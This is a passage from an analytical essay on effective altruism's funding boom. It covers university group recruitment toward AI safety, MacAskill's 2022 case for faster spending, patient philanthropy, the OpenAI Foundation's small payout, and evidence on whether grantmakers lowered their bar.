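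A LessWrong moderator defended the post as an honest report of feelings that wasn't presented as anything more. The moderator also thought Sam's mistake was understandable. At least one event had cost about $500 per person per night, including other venue expenses, and organisers had put guests in many Berkeley hotel rooms at around $230. Sam still thought it was right to take the grant and wanted other people considering the field to know what to expect.

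### A group president resigns

Most complaints about student groups in 2022 came from outsiders, but *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023) gave an insider's account. Its author, Dave, had just resigned as president of the Columbia University group. Three months after he got involved, the movement had flown him to San Francisco for its main conference and a retreat for longtermist organisers. Almost everyone at the retreat told him AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, had no time to read opposing arguments, and went home convinced. He took several months to "sober up", and rereading Hawking's post helped.

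He then treated other students in much the same way. At the end of one intro fellowship, he asked the five participants what they considered the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

Dave thought it was a bad sign that two students with no background in AI had come to this view so quickly. Commenters replied that two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and that nobody expects people to study climate science before they worry about the climate. Both objections are fair, but Dave's own behaviour supports Hawking's argument better than the students' answers do. He had given his time to the people who already agreed with him, and after a few years of that, a group could consist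 mostly of AI safety enthusiasts even if its reading list were balanced.

A commenter who used to work with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, wrote that its workshops had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people open to new ideas. Many of its staff were convinced that AI was dangerous, but the commenter had never heard them use the workshops to promote that view.

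Dave called his own pay as an organiser "outrageous", without giving the amount. He said the money hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and he thought most organisers came from wealthy families and would have done the work anyway. He wanted funders to pay only those who needed the money, or to cut the rate to about $15 an hour. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, replied that a wage had let her run her own group instead of taking other part-time jobs. She agreed that organisers shouldn't expect pay by default, and said CEA was considering ending its stipends.

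A student from another university felt sure they could get CEA funding by lying about prioritising AI safety, but had refused to do it. McCurdy, however, said CEA most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding them. The student hadn't tested their belief by applying, so the story is evidence about CEA's reputation rather than its decisions, but such a reputation can be enough to keep sceptics from applying.

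Other commenters gave a less sinister reason for the focus on AI. A donor can buy mosquito nets without recruiting anybody, but AI safety needs people who can work out for themselves what to do. Student groups can therefore contribute more to AI safety, even if the two causes are equally important.

MacAskill thought organisers were drawn to counting new AI safety researchers because that was much easier than counting people who had thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from effective altruism. James had proposed a smaller version of this in his reply to Hawking, recommending more groups devoted to single causes. A student who joins an AI safety group at least knows what the organisers want. But one commenter feared that a split would leave each side with fewer people to disagree with.

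### The return of growth

CEA has since made growth, which it calls "Community Building 101", central to its strategy. hbesceli, who had returned to CEA as a fund manager and left in March 2026, thought that was advice for start-ups. hbesceli argued that people who mainly want more workers in AI safety should recruit for it openly, rather than invite students to ask how to do the most good after deciding where those students should end up.

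Tristan Katz answered that science teachers explain how a cell works while encouraging pupils to question things, and that organisers could teach the movement's conclusions the same way. When asked whether those conclusions were as certain as cell biology, he said they were more like economics. That makes the comparison less reassuring, because a good economics course spends much of its time on disagreements among economists.

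McCurdy, who now leads CEA's work on growth, replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it, and that CEA needs some way to measure whether they do. She accepted that every such measure is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Richard Chappell added that if the movement works well, failing to grow would also be extremely harmful.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worried that the rest of effective altruism could plausibly end up mainly supplying recruits to Anthropic. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic accounted for only a tiny share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommended.

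James Herbert cited the best data in the discussion, the movement's 2024 survey. It found that overall satisfaction had held steady, and that older members were less satisfied but no more likely to expect to leave. CEA adopted its growth strategy too late for the survey to show much of its effect, and a survey of members misses most people who gave up after their first session.

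## The case for spending faster

Chappell's point that failing to grow can also do great harm had been central to MacAskill's May 2022 essay. MacAskill thought the movement, now that it had money, could do harm by damaging its own culture, backing harmful projects or spending most of the money badly. It could also fail by omission, leaving good things undone because its members thought too small. He thought omission was more likely and harder to notice.

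A failed project leaves disappointed donors and staff, and often somebody writes about it, but there is no one to blame for a project that nobody starts. MacAskill asked readers how often they had heard someone criticised for not founding an organisation that should have existed. He had given a talk on earning to give in 2012 at MIT, where Bankman-Fried was a student, and he remarked that nobody would have berated him for not giving it. Critics have since blamed him for his connection with Bankman-Fried. The talk no longer works as an example of success, but the criticism fits his point that people get blamed for what they do.

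Venture capitalists struggle to get founders to take enough risks, so they let the successful ones become extremely rich. The founder of a successful charity might do more good than Uber but would still earn far less than Uber's early employees, and would face just as much criticism if the charity failed. MacAskill also thought that expanding organisations required a lot of management, which few people enjoy. Commenters Rob Mitchell and Patrick Gruban objected that they enjoyed managing very much, and Mitchell worried that describing management this way would put off the people the movement needed.

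MacAskill thought people were also too timid because of what he called the bureaucrat's curse, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. When everyone can veto a plan, the most pessimistic person decides. If each of ten advisers has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, it goes ahead only 35% of the time. He had seen people abandon plans after one strong objection because going ahead felt irresponsible. His remedy for both curses was to follow the median opinion.

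One missing project did come up under his essay. A volunteer in Austin, Texas, had asked the EA Infrastructure Fund for a full-time salary to build a local group. The fund said no, the volunteer found other work, and nobody was left to do the job. The volunteer took the rejection as a sign that funders didn't believe in such work. Two of the fund's managers replied that they had paid full-time organisers in Italy, Denmark, the Czech Republic and the Philippines. The fund's chair could remember very few applications for full-time city organising in the United States, and the volunteer decided the complaint was probably wrong. If the chair was right, most of the missing American organisers had never applied, so the fund had no record of them.

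MacAskill called for "judicious ambition". The judicious part included following his advice on appearances and independent thinking, closing weak projects, and consulting other people about possible harm. The ambitious part meant starting projects that could grow to use much more money, paying to save time, and trying things out instead of studying them at length.

He also wrote that making projects "maximally cost-effective" now mattered less than making them able to grow. Joel McGuire objected that effective altruists should never stop caring about cost-effectiveness, and suggested a better way to put it. Suppose treating a rare, painful disease does 10 units of good per $1,000, but only for the first $100,000, after which no patients are left. Cash transfers do 5 units per $1,000 at any scale. A donor with $100,000 should choose the treatment, which does 1,000 units of good, compared with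 500 for cash. A donor with $10 million who must choose one should choose cash, which does 50,000 units, while the treatment still does 1,000. Both donors care equally about cost-effectiveness, but the second has to measure it over a larger sum.

### Two billion dollars a year

MacAskill estimated that the movement could give away about $2 billion a year without touching its capital. He assumed a return of 5% above inflation, which implies assets of about $40 billion. Bankman-Fried and Wang had an estimated $29.9 billion between them, which would return about $1.5 billion a year at that rate. For the sake of argument, MacAskill supposed that the Future Fund would grant $300 million in 2022. That was $1.2 billion less than the two men's yearly return, so their fortunes would keep growing. He thought $300 million might be about 30% of all the money the movement moved that year, which puts the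 total at about $1 billion, half of what he thought it could give away.

This shortfall was real only if the fortunes were worth what the estimates said, the owners could sell their shares for cash, and the shares kept earning 5%. MacAskill warned readers that crypto assets were volatile and hard to value. On the day he published, the commenter keith_wynroe pointed out that FTX's valuation probably dated from its last sale of shares in January. Shares in Coinbase, a similar, publicly traded company, had fallen about 62% since then. Marking down the whole $29.9 billion by the same percentage leaves $11.4 billion, with a yearly return of about $570 million. That reduces the shortfall from $1.2 billion to $270 million, and it disappeared when FTX collapsed that November.

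MacAskill's comparison with the Gates Foundation doesn't depend on FTX. The foundation was giving away about $6 billion a year, more than any other, but the assets behind it had grown from $100 billion in 2000, adjusted for inflation, to $316 billion, including $120 billion that Warren Buffett had pledged. Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates wanted the foundation to spend everything within 20 years of their deaths. If they lived another 30 years, it would have 50 years and would need to give away more than $17 billion a year. MacAskill drew no conclusion about the ideal rate of spending, but the example shows that a fortune can grow faster than even a large, experienced staff gives it away.

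### The $200 retreat place

MacAskill compared the cost of an introductory retreat with the value of one very large donor. Suppose a place at the retreat costs $200 and might inspire the guest to earn and donate $100 million. If the chance of that is better than 1 in 500,000, the place raises more than it costs on average. MacAskill believed the true chance was "orders of magnitude larger".

He assumed that $200 covers the whole cost, that a dollar donated decades later is worth as much as one spent now, that the guest would otherwise have donated nothing, and that the retreat does no harm. Jeff Kaufman replied that $200 was very low, since housing alone could cost that much per person. If a place costs $1,000, and the $100 million donation arrives after 20 years, the donation is worth about $38 million today at a 5% annual discount rate. The retreat then needs about a 1 in 38,000 chance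 of producing the donation to break even, which is 13 times the chance needed under the original assumptions.

As a rough estimate, suppose three of the 7,400 active members Todd counted in 2021 will each give $100 million, or about 1 in 2,500 members. If one guest in ten becomes an active member, and the retreat deserves a tenth of the credit, the chance per guest is 1 in 250,000. This easily passes MacAskill's test but fails the stricter one. Changing any of these guesses could reverse the result. A retreat might also produce a good researcher, so it could be worthwhile even if it never finds a rich donor.

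The test is least useful for the decisions that upset people. Even if a retreat is worth holding at $200 per guest, an organiser still has to ask what another $800 per guest would add. To break even, the extra money would need to raise the chance of a $100 million donor by 1 in 125,000 for each guest, and nicer rooms probably do much less than that. MacAskill agreed that organisers should choose the cheaper option if it worked equally well.

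### One hundred small grants

He made a similar argument for trying many projects at once. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 achieve nothing, but one reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 120% as much good per dollar as the funder's least valuable current grants. Spending the $100 million that way does as much good as spending $120 million on those grants, a gain of $20 million. The experiments cost $10 million, so the net gain is $10 million.

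The break-even hit rate is the cost of one grant divided by the gain from one hit, which is $100,000 divided by $20 million, or 1 in 200. The hit rate in MacAskill's example is 1 in 100, twice the break-even rate. The break-even rate depends heavily on the size and quality of the discovery.

| Money the discovery can use | Good done per dollar, compared with the usual | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
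| $100 million | 120% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 105% | 2% |
| $20 million | 120% | 2.5% |
| $20 million | 105% | 10% |

MacAskill noted that he had ignored inflation and investment returns and assumed that nobody could spot the hit in advance. The funder must also recognise the hit afterwards. Putting $100 million into a false hit that does only 90% as much good as usual would lose $10 million, the whole profit from the experiment. If every failed grant also did $100,000 worth of harm, the required hit rate would double to about 1%.

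A trial can show whether a health programme works at a larger scale, but a funder who tries 100 student groups or research projects in AI safety may still not know two years later which one was the big success. The funder can mistake rapid hiring and a good reputation for success, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators risked doing. Small experiments are a good idea when their results are visible. Otherwise, the funder has to spend part of the budget on finding out what happened.

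### The return on community building

Community building could be worth funding as an investment if it raised more money than it cost. MacAskill estimated that the movement had spent about $200 million on it and generated more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried and Wang's $29.9 billion made up almost all of the money generated.

In a footnote, MacAskill said he thought the return should be much higher than 10 to 1 even for readers who doubted that anyone would repeat FTX's success. That would require community building to have produced well over $2 billion from people outside FTX. He mentioned one such person, unnamed, who was earning to give and had more than $1 billion, and several others likely to give hundreds of millions. The billionaire's fortune alone would make the return 5 to 1. Adding, say, five people who each give $300 million would bring it to 12.5 to 1. His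 fallback figure was therefore plausible, but most of this money was still only promised too.

Counting only money that reached grantees gives a much lower return on FTX. The Future Fund granted around $100 million before the collapse, or 50 cents for each dollar the movement had spent on community building. That isn't a fair total, because it leaves out what the same community did for other donors and for research. But the 150 to 1 ratio came from treating one company's share price as donations.

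Toby Ord had earlier estimated that each Giving What We Can pledge was worth about $70,000, and people had told MacAskill this was too optimistic. MacAskill replied in 2022 that if Bankman-Fried gave away his fortune and the other 7,000 members gave nothing, each pledge would be worth $2 million on average. Dividing Bankman-Fried's $24 billion by 7,000 gives $3.4 million. MacAskill was right that when a few people account for most of the results, an average taken before one of them appears will be too low, though an average that counts money that never arrives will be too high.

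Both figures are averages over all past spending. Organisers probably approached the most promising people and universities first, so the next $200 million would likely raise less than the last.

### Buying time with money

If money is plentiful and capable people are scarce, it makes sense to spend money to give those people more working hours. Jonas Vollmer, commenting on Rosenfeld's post, wrote that most effective altruists he had met valued their time too little. He feared that frugal options at events would encourage people to spend hours on tasks such as cooking when they could have done something more useful. He still opposed luxuries that didn't help anyone work. A hotel with better Wi-Fi could be worth paying for, but a nicer room usually wasn't.

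Linch believed he had lost much more by spending too little than by spending too much. His mistake was usually to skip an event because the bus would take four hours, without considering a taxi. He had rarely compared the two and wrongly chosen the bus. Small failures by omission like these are easy to overlook because a missed event leaves no record of spending.

Commenters disagreed about whether the argument justified business-class flights. One thought the seats were never worth two or three times the price. Another, Buck, replied that the ratio was irrelevant and that travellers should compare the extra cost with the extra benefit. He could sleep in a lie-flat seat, but otherwise arrived tired and unproductive. If the better seat costs $2,000 more and saves eight working hours, it is worth buying for someone whose time is worth at least $250 an hour. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has chronic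 fatigue, could lose more than a day of work after an ordinary long flight, but he mostly paid for business class himself because charging it to an employer felt strange.

The same calculation can justify absurd spending. A commenter called DB imagined a prominent effective altruist who gains an hour of work a week, worth $100, by paying someone $50 to brush their teeth. Matthew Dahlhausen predicted that someone in the movement would eventually buy a private plane or helicopter on these grounds, and that others in the movement would argue about it while the press covered it.

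Trevor Levin described a more ordinary mistake, in which groups wouldn't spend a few hours to save thousands of dollars. He proposed that people decide what an hour of their time is worth and stick to it, even if the figure is lower than they would like. Without a fixed rate, people can value their time highly to justify a taxi, then ignore that value when they want a long lunch. Imma added that people get used to buying time and may not stop if they move to work where their hours matter less.

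The value of saving people time also depends on what they do with it. Linch calculated that a party of 30 effective altruists whose time is worth $100 an hour costs $50 a minute. Aleks_K replied that most of them would otherwise have been having dinner with friends or relaxing, since people can do only so many hours of productive work a day. Buying time is easiest to defend for someone like a grantmaker with a long queue of applications, who would use the extra time to read more of them.

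### Costs outside the budget

MacAskill's calculation about retreats includes the chance of gaining a donor but not the chance of losing one. If seeing a lavish retreat has a 1 in 500,000 chance of driving away someone who would have given $100 million, the expected loss is $200, the full price of a place at the retreat. Nobody knows either probability. A retreat that excites 20 guests and quietly disgusts one could easily be worthwhile, but multiplying a tiny chance by a huge donation can't show this, because the same method can produce an equally large loss.

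In his memo, Habryka agreed that the movement had historically lacked important kinds of ambition, but he doubted that large-scale spending was worth it and had no hopeful plans that would improve much with a lot more money. He thought of the movement's wealth and reputation as borrowed from a few people, who would be watching for anyone exploiting their names or money. If they no longer saw a public benefit, they could stop giving, and members would be surprised by how little of the "pledged" money ever came. Spending quickly could then reduce the total available. ThomasWoodside likewise thought people underestimated how fast $50 billion could disappear through mismanagement, and gave Enron as an extreme example.

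MacAskill had included lasting damage to the movement's culture among the strongest reasons against spending much faster. This risk weakens his argument that building the capacity to give on a large scale keeps options open. He reasoned that the movement could leave this capacity idle if it later decided not to use it, whereas building it in an emergency would take years. But capacity consists largely of staff, salaries and expectations. An organisation that has hired 50 people can't easily go back to five, and members who leave because a friendly community has turned into a job market may not return when the money runs out.

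### Patient philanthropy

Some donors think that when they have more money than good projects, they should invest it now and give away more later, an approach called patient philanthropy. One million dollars earning 5% above inflation grows to about $11.5 million in 50 years and about $131 million in 100. If helping someone costs about the same then as now, a donor who waits a century can help about 131 times as many people.

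The economist Philip Trammell developed the theory of patient philanthropy. People usually prefer to have things sooner, so borrowers must pay them interest to wait. A donor who cares equally about people in 2026 and 2126 doesn't share that impatience and can earn the interest on behalf of future people. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), he added that such a donor must also consider what other funders will do. If a patient donor gives $10 million to a project now, an impatient donor who wanted to fund it may give less, so the gift may mostly save the impatient donor money.

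Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modeled donors with different degrees of patience funding the same public good. In the simplest cases, the more patient donors spend nothing at first and the less patient spend nothing later. The impatient donors gain an advantage by moving first, because they can spend everything early and leave the later years to the patient ones.

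MacAskill was more sympathetic to waiting to give than most effective altruists, since he didn't think the coming decade was much more likely to be decisive than the 2070s. But he argued that even patient donors should give something every year, because the best opportunities in any one year run out. He cited a simple model by Trammell in which a donor living at a moderately influential time spends 2.4% of their money a year. If the donor expects their influence to stay about the same for 50 years and then fall permanently to a tenth of that level, the rate is 0.83%. MacAskill warned that these numbers were only illustrative.

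Annual spending rates of 2.4% and 0.83% give MacAskill's case less support than he suggested. On $40 billion, they come to $960 million and about $330 million. The movement gave away roughly $420 million in 2021, and MacAskill's own assumptions put the 2022 total at about $1 billion, which would already reach the higher rate. To justify spending $2 billion a year or more, he needed another reason, such as a belief that the next few decades would be unusually important.

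Some people also object to waiting at all. In an example from *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025), a donor gives $10 billion through GiveDirectly to poor people, who put it in an index fund earning 7% a year. It would grow to about $8.7 trillion in a century. Recipients can invest the money themselves if they want to, so a donor who invests it for their descendants overrules those who would rather buy food or repair a roof. This is a good argument about cash for people alive today, but it is weaker for AI safety, where the people a donor most wants to help may not be born yet and can't choose for themselves.

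### How AI timelines change the answer

Even a donor who values all generations equally should worry that saved money will become useless. A thief or a government could take it, the heirs could stop caring, or civilisation could end. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* connects these worries to a yearly budget. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses a standard formula for the share of a portfolio to spend in each period:

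(rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the rate of return on investments, and δ is the discount rate, which for this donor is the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. η measures how quickly extra spending loses value. When η is 1, doubling the year's spending always adds the same amount of good, and the formula reduces to δ, so the donor should spend a share equal to that yearly chance. The table applies the formula to $40 billion with a 5% return.

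| Yearly chance that the money loses its use | Yearly spending if η is 1 | Yearly spending if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200 million | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $4 billion | $3 billion |

Someone who expects AI to transform the world within about ten years might put the yearly chance that the money loses its use near 10%, either because AI causes a catastrophe or because it makes everyone so rich that charity has little left to do. Someone who expects no such change this century might choose 0.5%. If η is 1, the first person should spend 20 times as much each year as the second, even if they agree about everything else. MacAskill's $2 billion corresponds to a yearly chance between these two.

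A donor who expects AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, in ten years might still have reason to spend unevenly. MacAskill suggested that enormous sums might be extremely valuable just before AGI arrives, for example to buy computing power, so the donor might keep a large reserve for year eight. Training researchers has to happen earlier because they need years to become useful, so the same donor could also fund generous fellowships now.

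### The OpenAI Foundation

Since 2025, people have applied MacAskill's argument to a much larger fortune. When OpenAI restructured that year, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about a quarter of the company. The Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and had granted about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. It had earlier committed $25 billion, without a deadline, to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

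One billion dollars is 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. American private foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would be over $8 billion, but the Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt. In March, *$1 billion is not enough* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argued that the Foundation should be giving away tens of billions a year whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing, the Foundation will get richer faster than it gives. If the company builds AI that ends poverty and cures cancer, the money will matter less afterwards. And if the company's value crashes, the Foundation will wish it had sold its shares earlier.

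The last of these is a good reason to sell shares, but the Foundation could put the proceeds in government bonds and give them away slowly. Effective altruists could have drawn the same lesson from FTX, where the danger was leaving promised money in one company's shares. The argument from transformative AI is stronger, although it depends on what the Foundation's board believes. Davidmanheim relied on OpenAI's public view that AGI would come within five years. Tobias Häberli replied that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, clearly thought something like that, but that the other board members' views were less clear.

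Michael Townsend challenged the argument from growth, saying that if OpenAI's value were about to rise a hundredfold in six years, many charities would rather have $10,000 then than $100 now. Davidmanheim answered that giving $20 billion a year out of $150 billion would cost the Foundation only about 13% of its eventual fortune. That figure covers only the first gift. Six yearly gifts would cost 11% if made at the end of each year, or 25% if made at the start. The Foundation would give away $120 billion and end up with $1.7 trillion to $3.7 trillion less. Davidmanheim's better reply was that nobody would know how to spend most of a $15 trillion endowment well, so losing part of it might not matter much.

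Häberli's main objection was practical. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and had first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. He didn't think a new foundation was timid for planning to give $1 billion so soon, and suggested that it publicly commit to raising its giving to 5% of its assets by 2028. Davidmanheim wanted it to give through GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Coefficient Giving while it hired its own staff. This would solve much of the problem in global health, where those organisations can already use large sums, but would do less for AI safety, where evaluators are already short of time.

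Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has become a good example of faster spending. It committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026. It also made a one-off increase in its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, from $175 million to $1 billion.

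Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained the hurry in a July conversation with the political theorist Rob Reich, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger expects the OpenAI Foundation and donors from the AI company Anthropic to bring in far more money, so the best opportunities available today may soon have other funders. If GiveWell's bar is now eight times the value of cash transfers and new donors push it down to five times within three years, a dollar given today does 1.6 times as much good as one given then. A donor who waits would need to earn about 17% a year to make up the difference.

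This reasoning depends on the forecast, and a similar forecast in 2022 was wrong. Berger thought the donors might have about $400 billion and could spend 10% of it, or $40 billion, a year, but he stressed that both numbers were very uncertain because they depended on the value of two companies. Reich pointed out that even wealthy donors have usually given away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year, and the funding bar might barely change.

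If the money comes, the 2022 problem of finding people to use it will return. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, argues that expanding the existing AI safety fellowships and research groups won't be enough. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* proposes that the Foundation work like a venture studio, which develops ideas for new organisations and then finds people to run them. Sutter Hill, one of the most successful venture studios, invested $3.1 billion in 2021, so spending billions a year this way is possible. But *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* warns that there would be too few suitable people at every stage, from founders to the managers overseeing each field.

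Reich has noticed that rich Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, give everything away in their lifetimes and employ few people, and he thinks they can usually manage only two of the three. He advised the OpenAI Foundation not to be afraid of hiring if it wanted to give away $100 billion quickly. Coefficient Giving has about 180 staff, more than Berger would have guessed ten years ago. At Coefficient Giving's 2026 rate of about $11 million per employee, the Foundation would need roughly 1,800 people to give away $20 billion a year.

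## Did grantmakers lower their standards?

The Future Fund had far fewer people than Coefficient Giving has now. It started with four, and in less than four months it made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its June 2022 update. The EA Forum's entry lists only about $100 million in grants up to November, perhaps because the fund's figure includes investments and money not yet paid out. People who wanted faster spending could attribute the pace to a bigger budget and plenty of outside help, while critics suspected that nobody was examining the grants closely. Nathan Young, judging from outside, had seen little evidence of lower standards.

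The funds' own reports supply some figures. A desk rejection is one made after a quick look, without a full assessment.

| Fund | Period | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EA Infrastructure Fund | May to August 2021 | 71% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | September to December 2021 | 78.5% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | January to April 2022 | just under 71% |
| Future Fund, open call | Spring 2022 | 4% |
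| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | 50%, or 37.4% counting desk rejections |
| Long-Term Future Fund | May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7%, or 19.3% counting desk rejections |

People could cite the 78.5% as evidence that the money had made funders lax, or the Future Fund's rejection of more than 95% of its applicants as evidence of the opposite.

### Why acceptance rates don't reveal the bar

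The Infrastructure Fund's managers themselves thought 71% looked high. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote in *EA Infrastructure Fund* that they had quickly reviewed their decisions and tentatively stood by them. The director of EA Funds, which runs the fund, spot-checked the grants and found very few that seemed perhaps below the bar. The managers said they might raise the bar if few of the grants turned out to be big successes. They had also shortened their public explanations to save time, in a year when the fund's giving nearly tripled, so outsiders had more grants to check and less information about each one.

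When the acceptance rate rose to 78.5%, *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of the increase to an unusually large share of applications from university groups, which the fund accepted more often than others. Such a shift could easily explain the increase without any change in how the fund treated either kind of applicant. Suppose the fund accepts 90% of applications from university groups and 65% of the rest. If university groups submit about a quarter of all applications, the overall rate is 71%. If they submit just over half, it is 78.5%.

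A fund's acceptance rate can also fall when it lowers its standards. Suppose a fund accepts the best 60 of 100 applications one year. If news of easy money brought in 300 applications the next year, and the fund lowered its standards and accepted 90, its acceptance rate would halve even though it was funding projects it would have rejected before. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, so its pool of applicants probably changed a good deal.

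The Future Fund's 4% acceptance rate is even harder to interpret. The fund had advertised widely on Twitter, and a large majority of the applications had so little to do with its aims that staff could reject them quickly. Initial reviewers scored every proposal out of ten. About 340 of the 1,700 scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or roughly 61. It accepted about eight of the rest. The fund rejected more than four in five of the applications that its own reviewers thought deserved fairly close consideration, which is better evidence of selectiveness than the 4%. But its reviewers' scores can't be compared with those at other funds.

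Even a single fund's acceptance rate depends on how the fund calculates it. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the 50% and 37.4% figures for the Long-Term Future Fund, along with a median response time of 29 days. The fund's appeal for donations later that year reported 263 grants from 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, or 30%.

The fund's acceptance rate then dropped to 19.3%, while applications held roughly steady at about 75 a month. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, explained that the bar for funding rose after FTX's collapse, rose several more times as the fund ran short of cash, and peaked around September 2023. The lower acceptance rate fits this account, but on its own it could also reflect weaker applicants that year.

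### Judging old grants by a new bar

A better test is to have the same people judge old and new projects together. Open Philanthropy did something close to this after FTX collapsed. It paused most new longtermist commitments and ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, asking which of any two it would choose if it could make only one. Sometimes it split a grant, because the first million dollars might be worth much more to an organisation than the second. It then decided how far down the list it could afford to fund.

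Karnofsky (2023) reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that about $40 of every $100 Open Philanthropy had granted would clear the new bar outright. Another $30 would clear it only under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate, and the remaining $30 would fail. Karnofsky, who had led the exercise, thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify. The Long-Term Future Fund made a similar comparison using its old numerical ratings and found that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have missed its new bar, assuming the ratings were consistent.

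Both funders therefore had a much lower bar in 2022 than in 2023. Neither compared 2022 with the years before the money arrived, so we can't tell from these figures how far the bar fell during the boom. The clearest sign that it did fall is the "default to yes" that Open Philanthropy tried in late 2021.

Karnofsky stressed that the other 45% of the money had not gone to "bad" grants. A funding overhang can justify a lower bar. Suppose a funder has more money than it can use, and its spare dollars would eventually do only four units of good each. It should then fund a project that does five units per dollar. If another funder collapses and leaves behind projects that do eight, the remaining funder should support those first, but its earlier decision was still correct.

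Open Philanthropy's ranking of its grants can't show how carefully the organization had examined them. Team leaders ranked the grants their own teams had made, and Karnofsky mostly deferred to them. If the teams had overestimated every project by 50%, the order would have been the same. He also admitted that he had never trusted direct estimates of the value of each dollar enough to act on them.

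Readers asked him to publish the list. The commenter weeatquince wanted longtermist funders to be as open about their bar as GiveWell is. Jonas Vollmer offered to let Open Philanthropy publish the Atlas Fellowship's rank even if it was poor, and Peter Wildeford and Oliver Habryka made the same offer for their organisations. Vollmer later withdrew his support for publication because he expected people to misread the ranks. Linchuan Zhang joked that he would volunteer any organisation he founded, provided it ranked well. A list of volunteers would indeed probably leave out many of the weakest grants.

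The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* avoids some of these objections by describing invented but representative projects that the fund would support at different budgets. Donors can see what an extra dollar would buy without the fund embarrassing real applicants. If the fund had published a list like this every year from 2019, readers could have tracked changes in its standards.

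### How the Future Fund checked its grants

Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, complained in the spring of 2022 that some people seemed to think its procedure was "YOLO #sendit". Two people had read every open-call application, and at least two more experts had looked at most of those the fund accepted. The staff often consulted more than a dozen outside advisers and got a lot of help from Open Philanthropy. This made the grants better checked, but it also made the two funders' judgements less independent than one would expect from their separate budgets.

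The open call took about twice as much staff time as the fund had hoped, largely because people kept debating borderline cases. The staff wanted to spend less time on such cases in the next call. That is sensible if the only question is whether a project is slightly better or worse than keeping the money, because a mistake either way does little harm.

Regranting was quicker. More than 100 regrantors had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff screened recommendations mainly for possible harm, usually within 72 hours. One regrantor found a paper on the treaty banning biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

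Regrantors' pay depended on the quantity and quality of their grants, and partly on whether the fund later supported projects they had started. More than half of them had made no grants by June, even though paying for quantity could encourage careless giving.

Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, without giving much extra weight to the regrantors' opinions. The other 20% came to about $6 million, less than 5% of what the fund had given out. This estimate is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much regranting lowered standards, but the people who designed the programme made it only months after the programme started, when they couldn't know how the projects would turn out.

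The small grants that had made Young uneasy used little of the fund's money. The fund had made 119 grants of under $50,000, almost half of its total number, and together they cost about $2 million. Carelessness with students could therefore damage the movement's culture, but it couldn't waste much of the budget. The 41 largest grants totaled $109 million. More than half of the fund's money, $73 million, went to 25 grants that the staff had found themselves, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, and about $14 million for CEA.

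Grantmakers had a good reason to check the small grants lightly. As a rough estimate, five people working 50 hours a week for 15 weeks have 3,750 hours, so they had to review about $35,000 of grants an hour. Regrants of under $50,000 averaged about $18,000. Spending ten hours investigating one would have delayed about $350,000 of other grants.

An overhang makes wasted money matter less, but a harmful project still does just as much damage. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing $1 million worth of damage. A check that would catch half of such cases is worth $5,000 whether the fund has $10 million or $1 billion. The fund was therefore right to concentrate its regrant screening on harm. It is less certain that 72 hours was enough. Zhang and colleagues mention projects that looked good to the Long-Term Future Fund until it learned surprising, often private, information and rejected them.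 A quick screen could easily miss such information.

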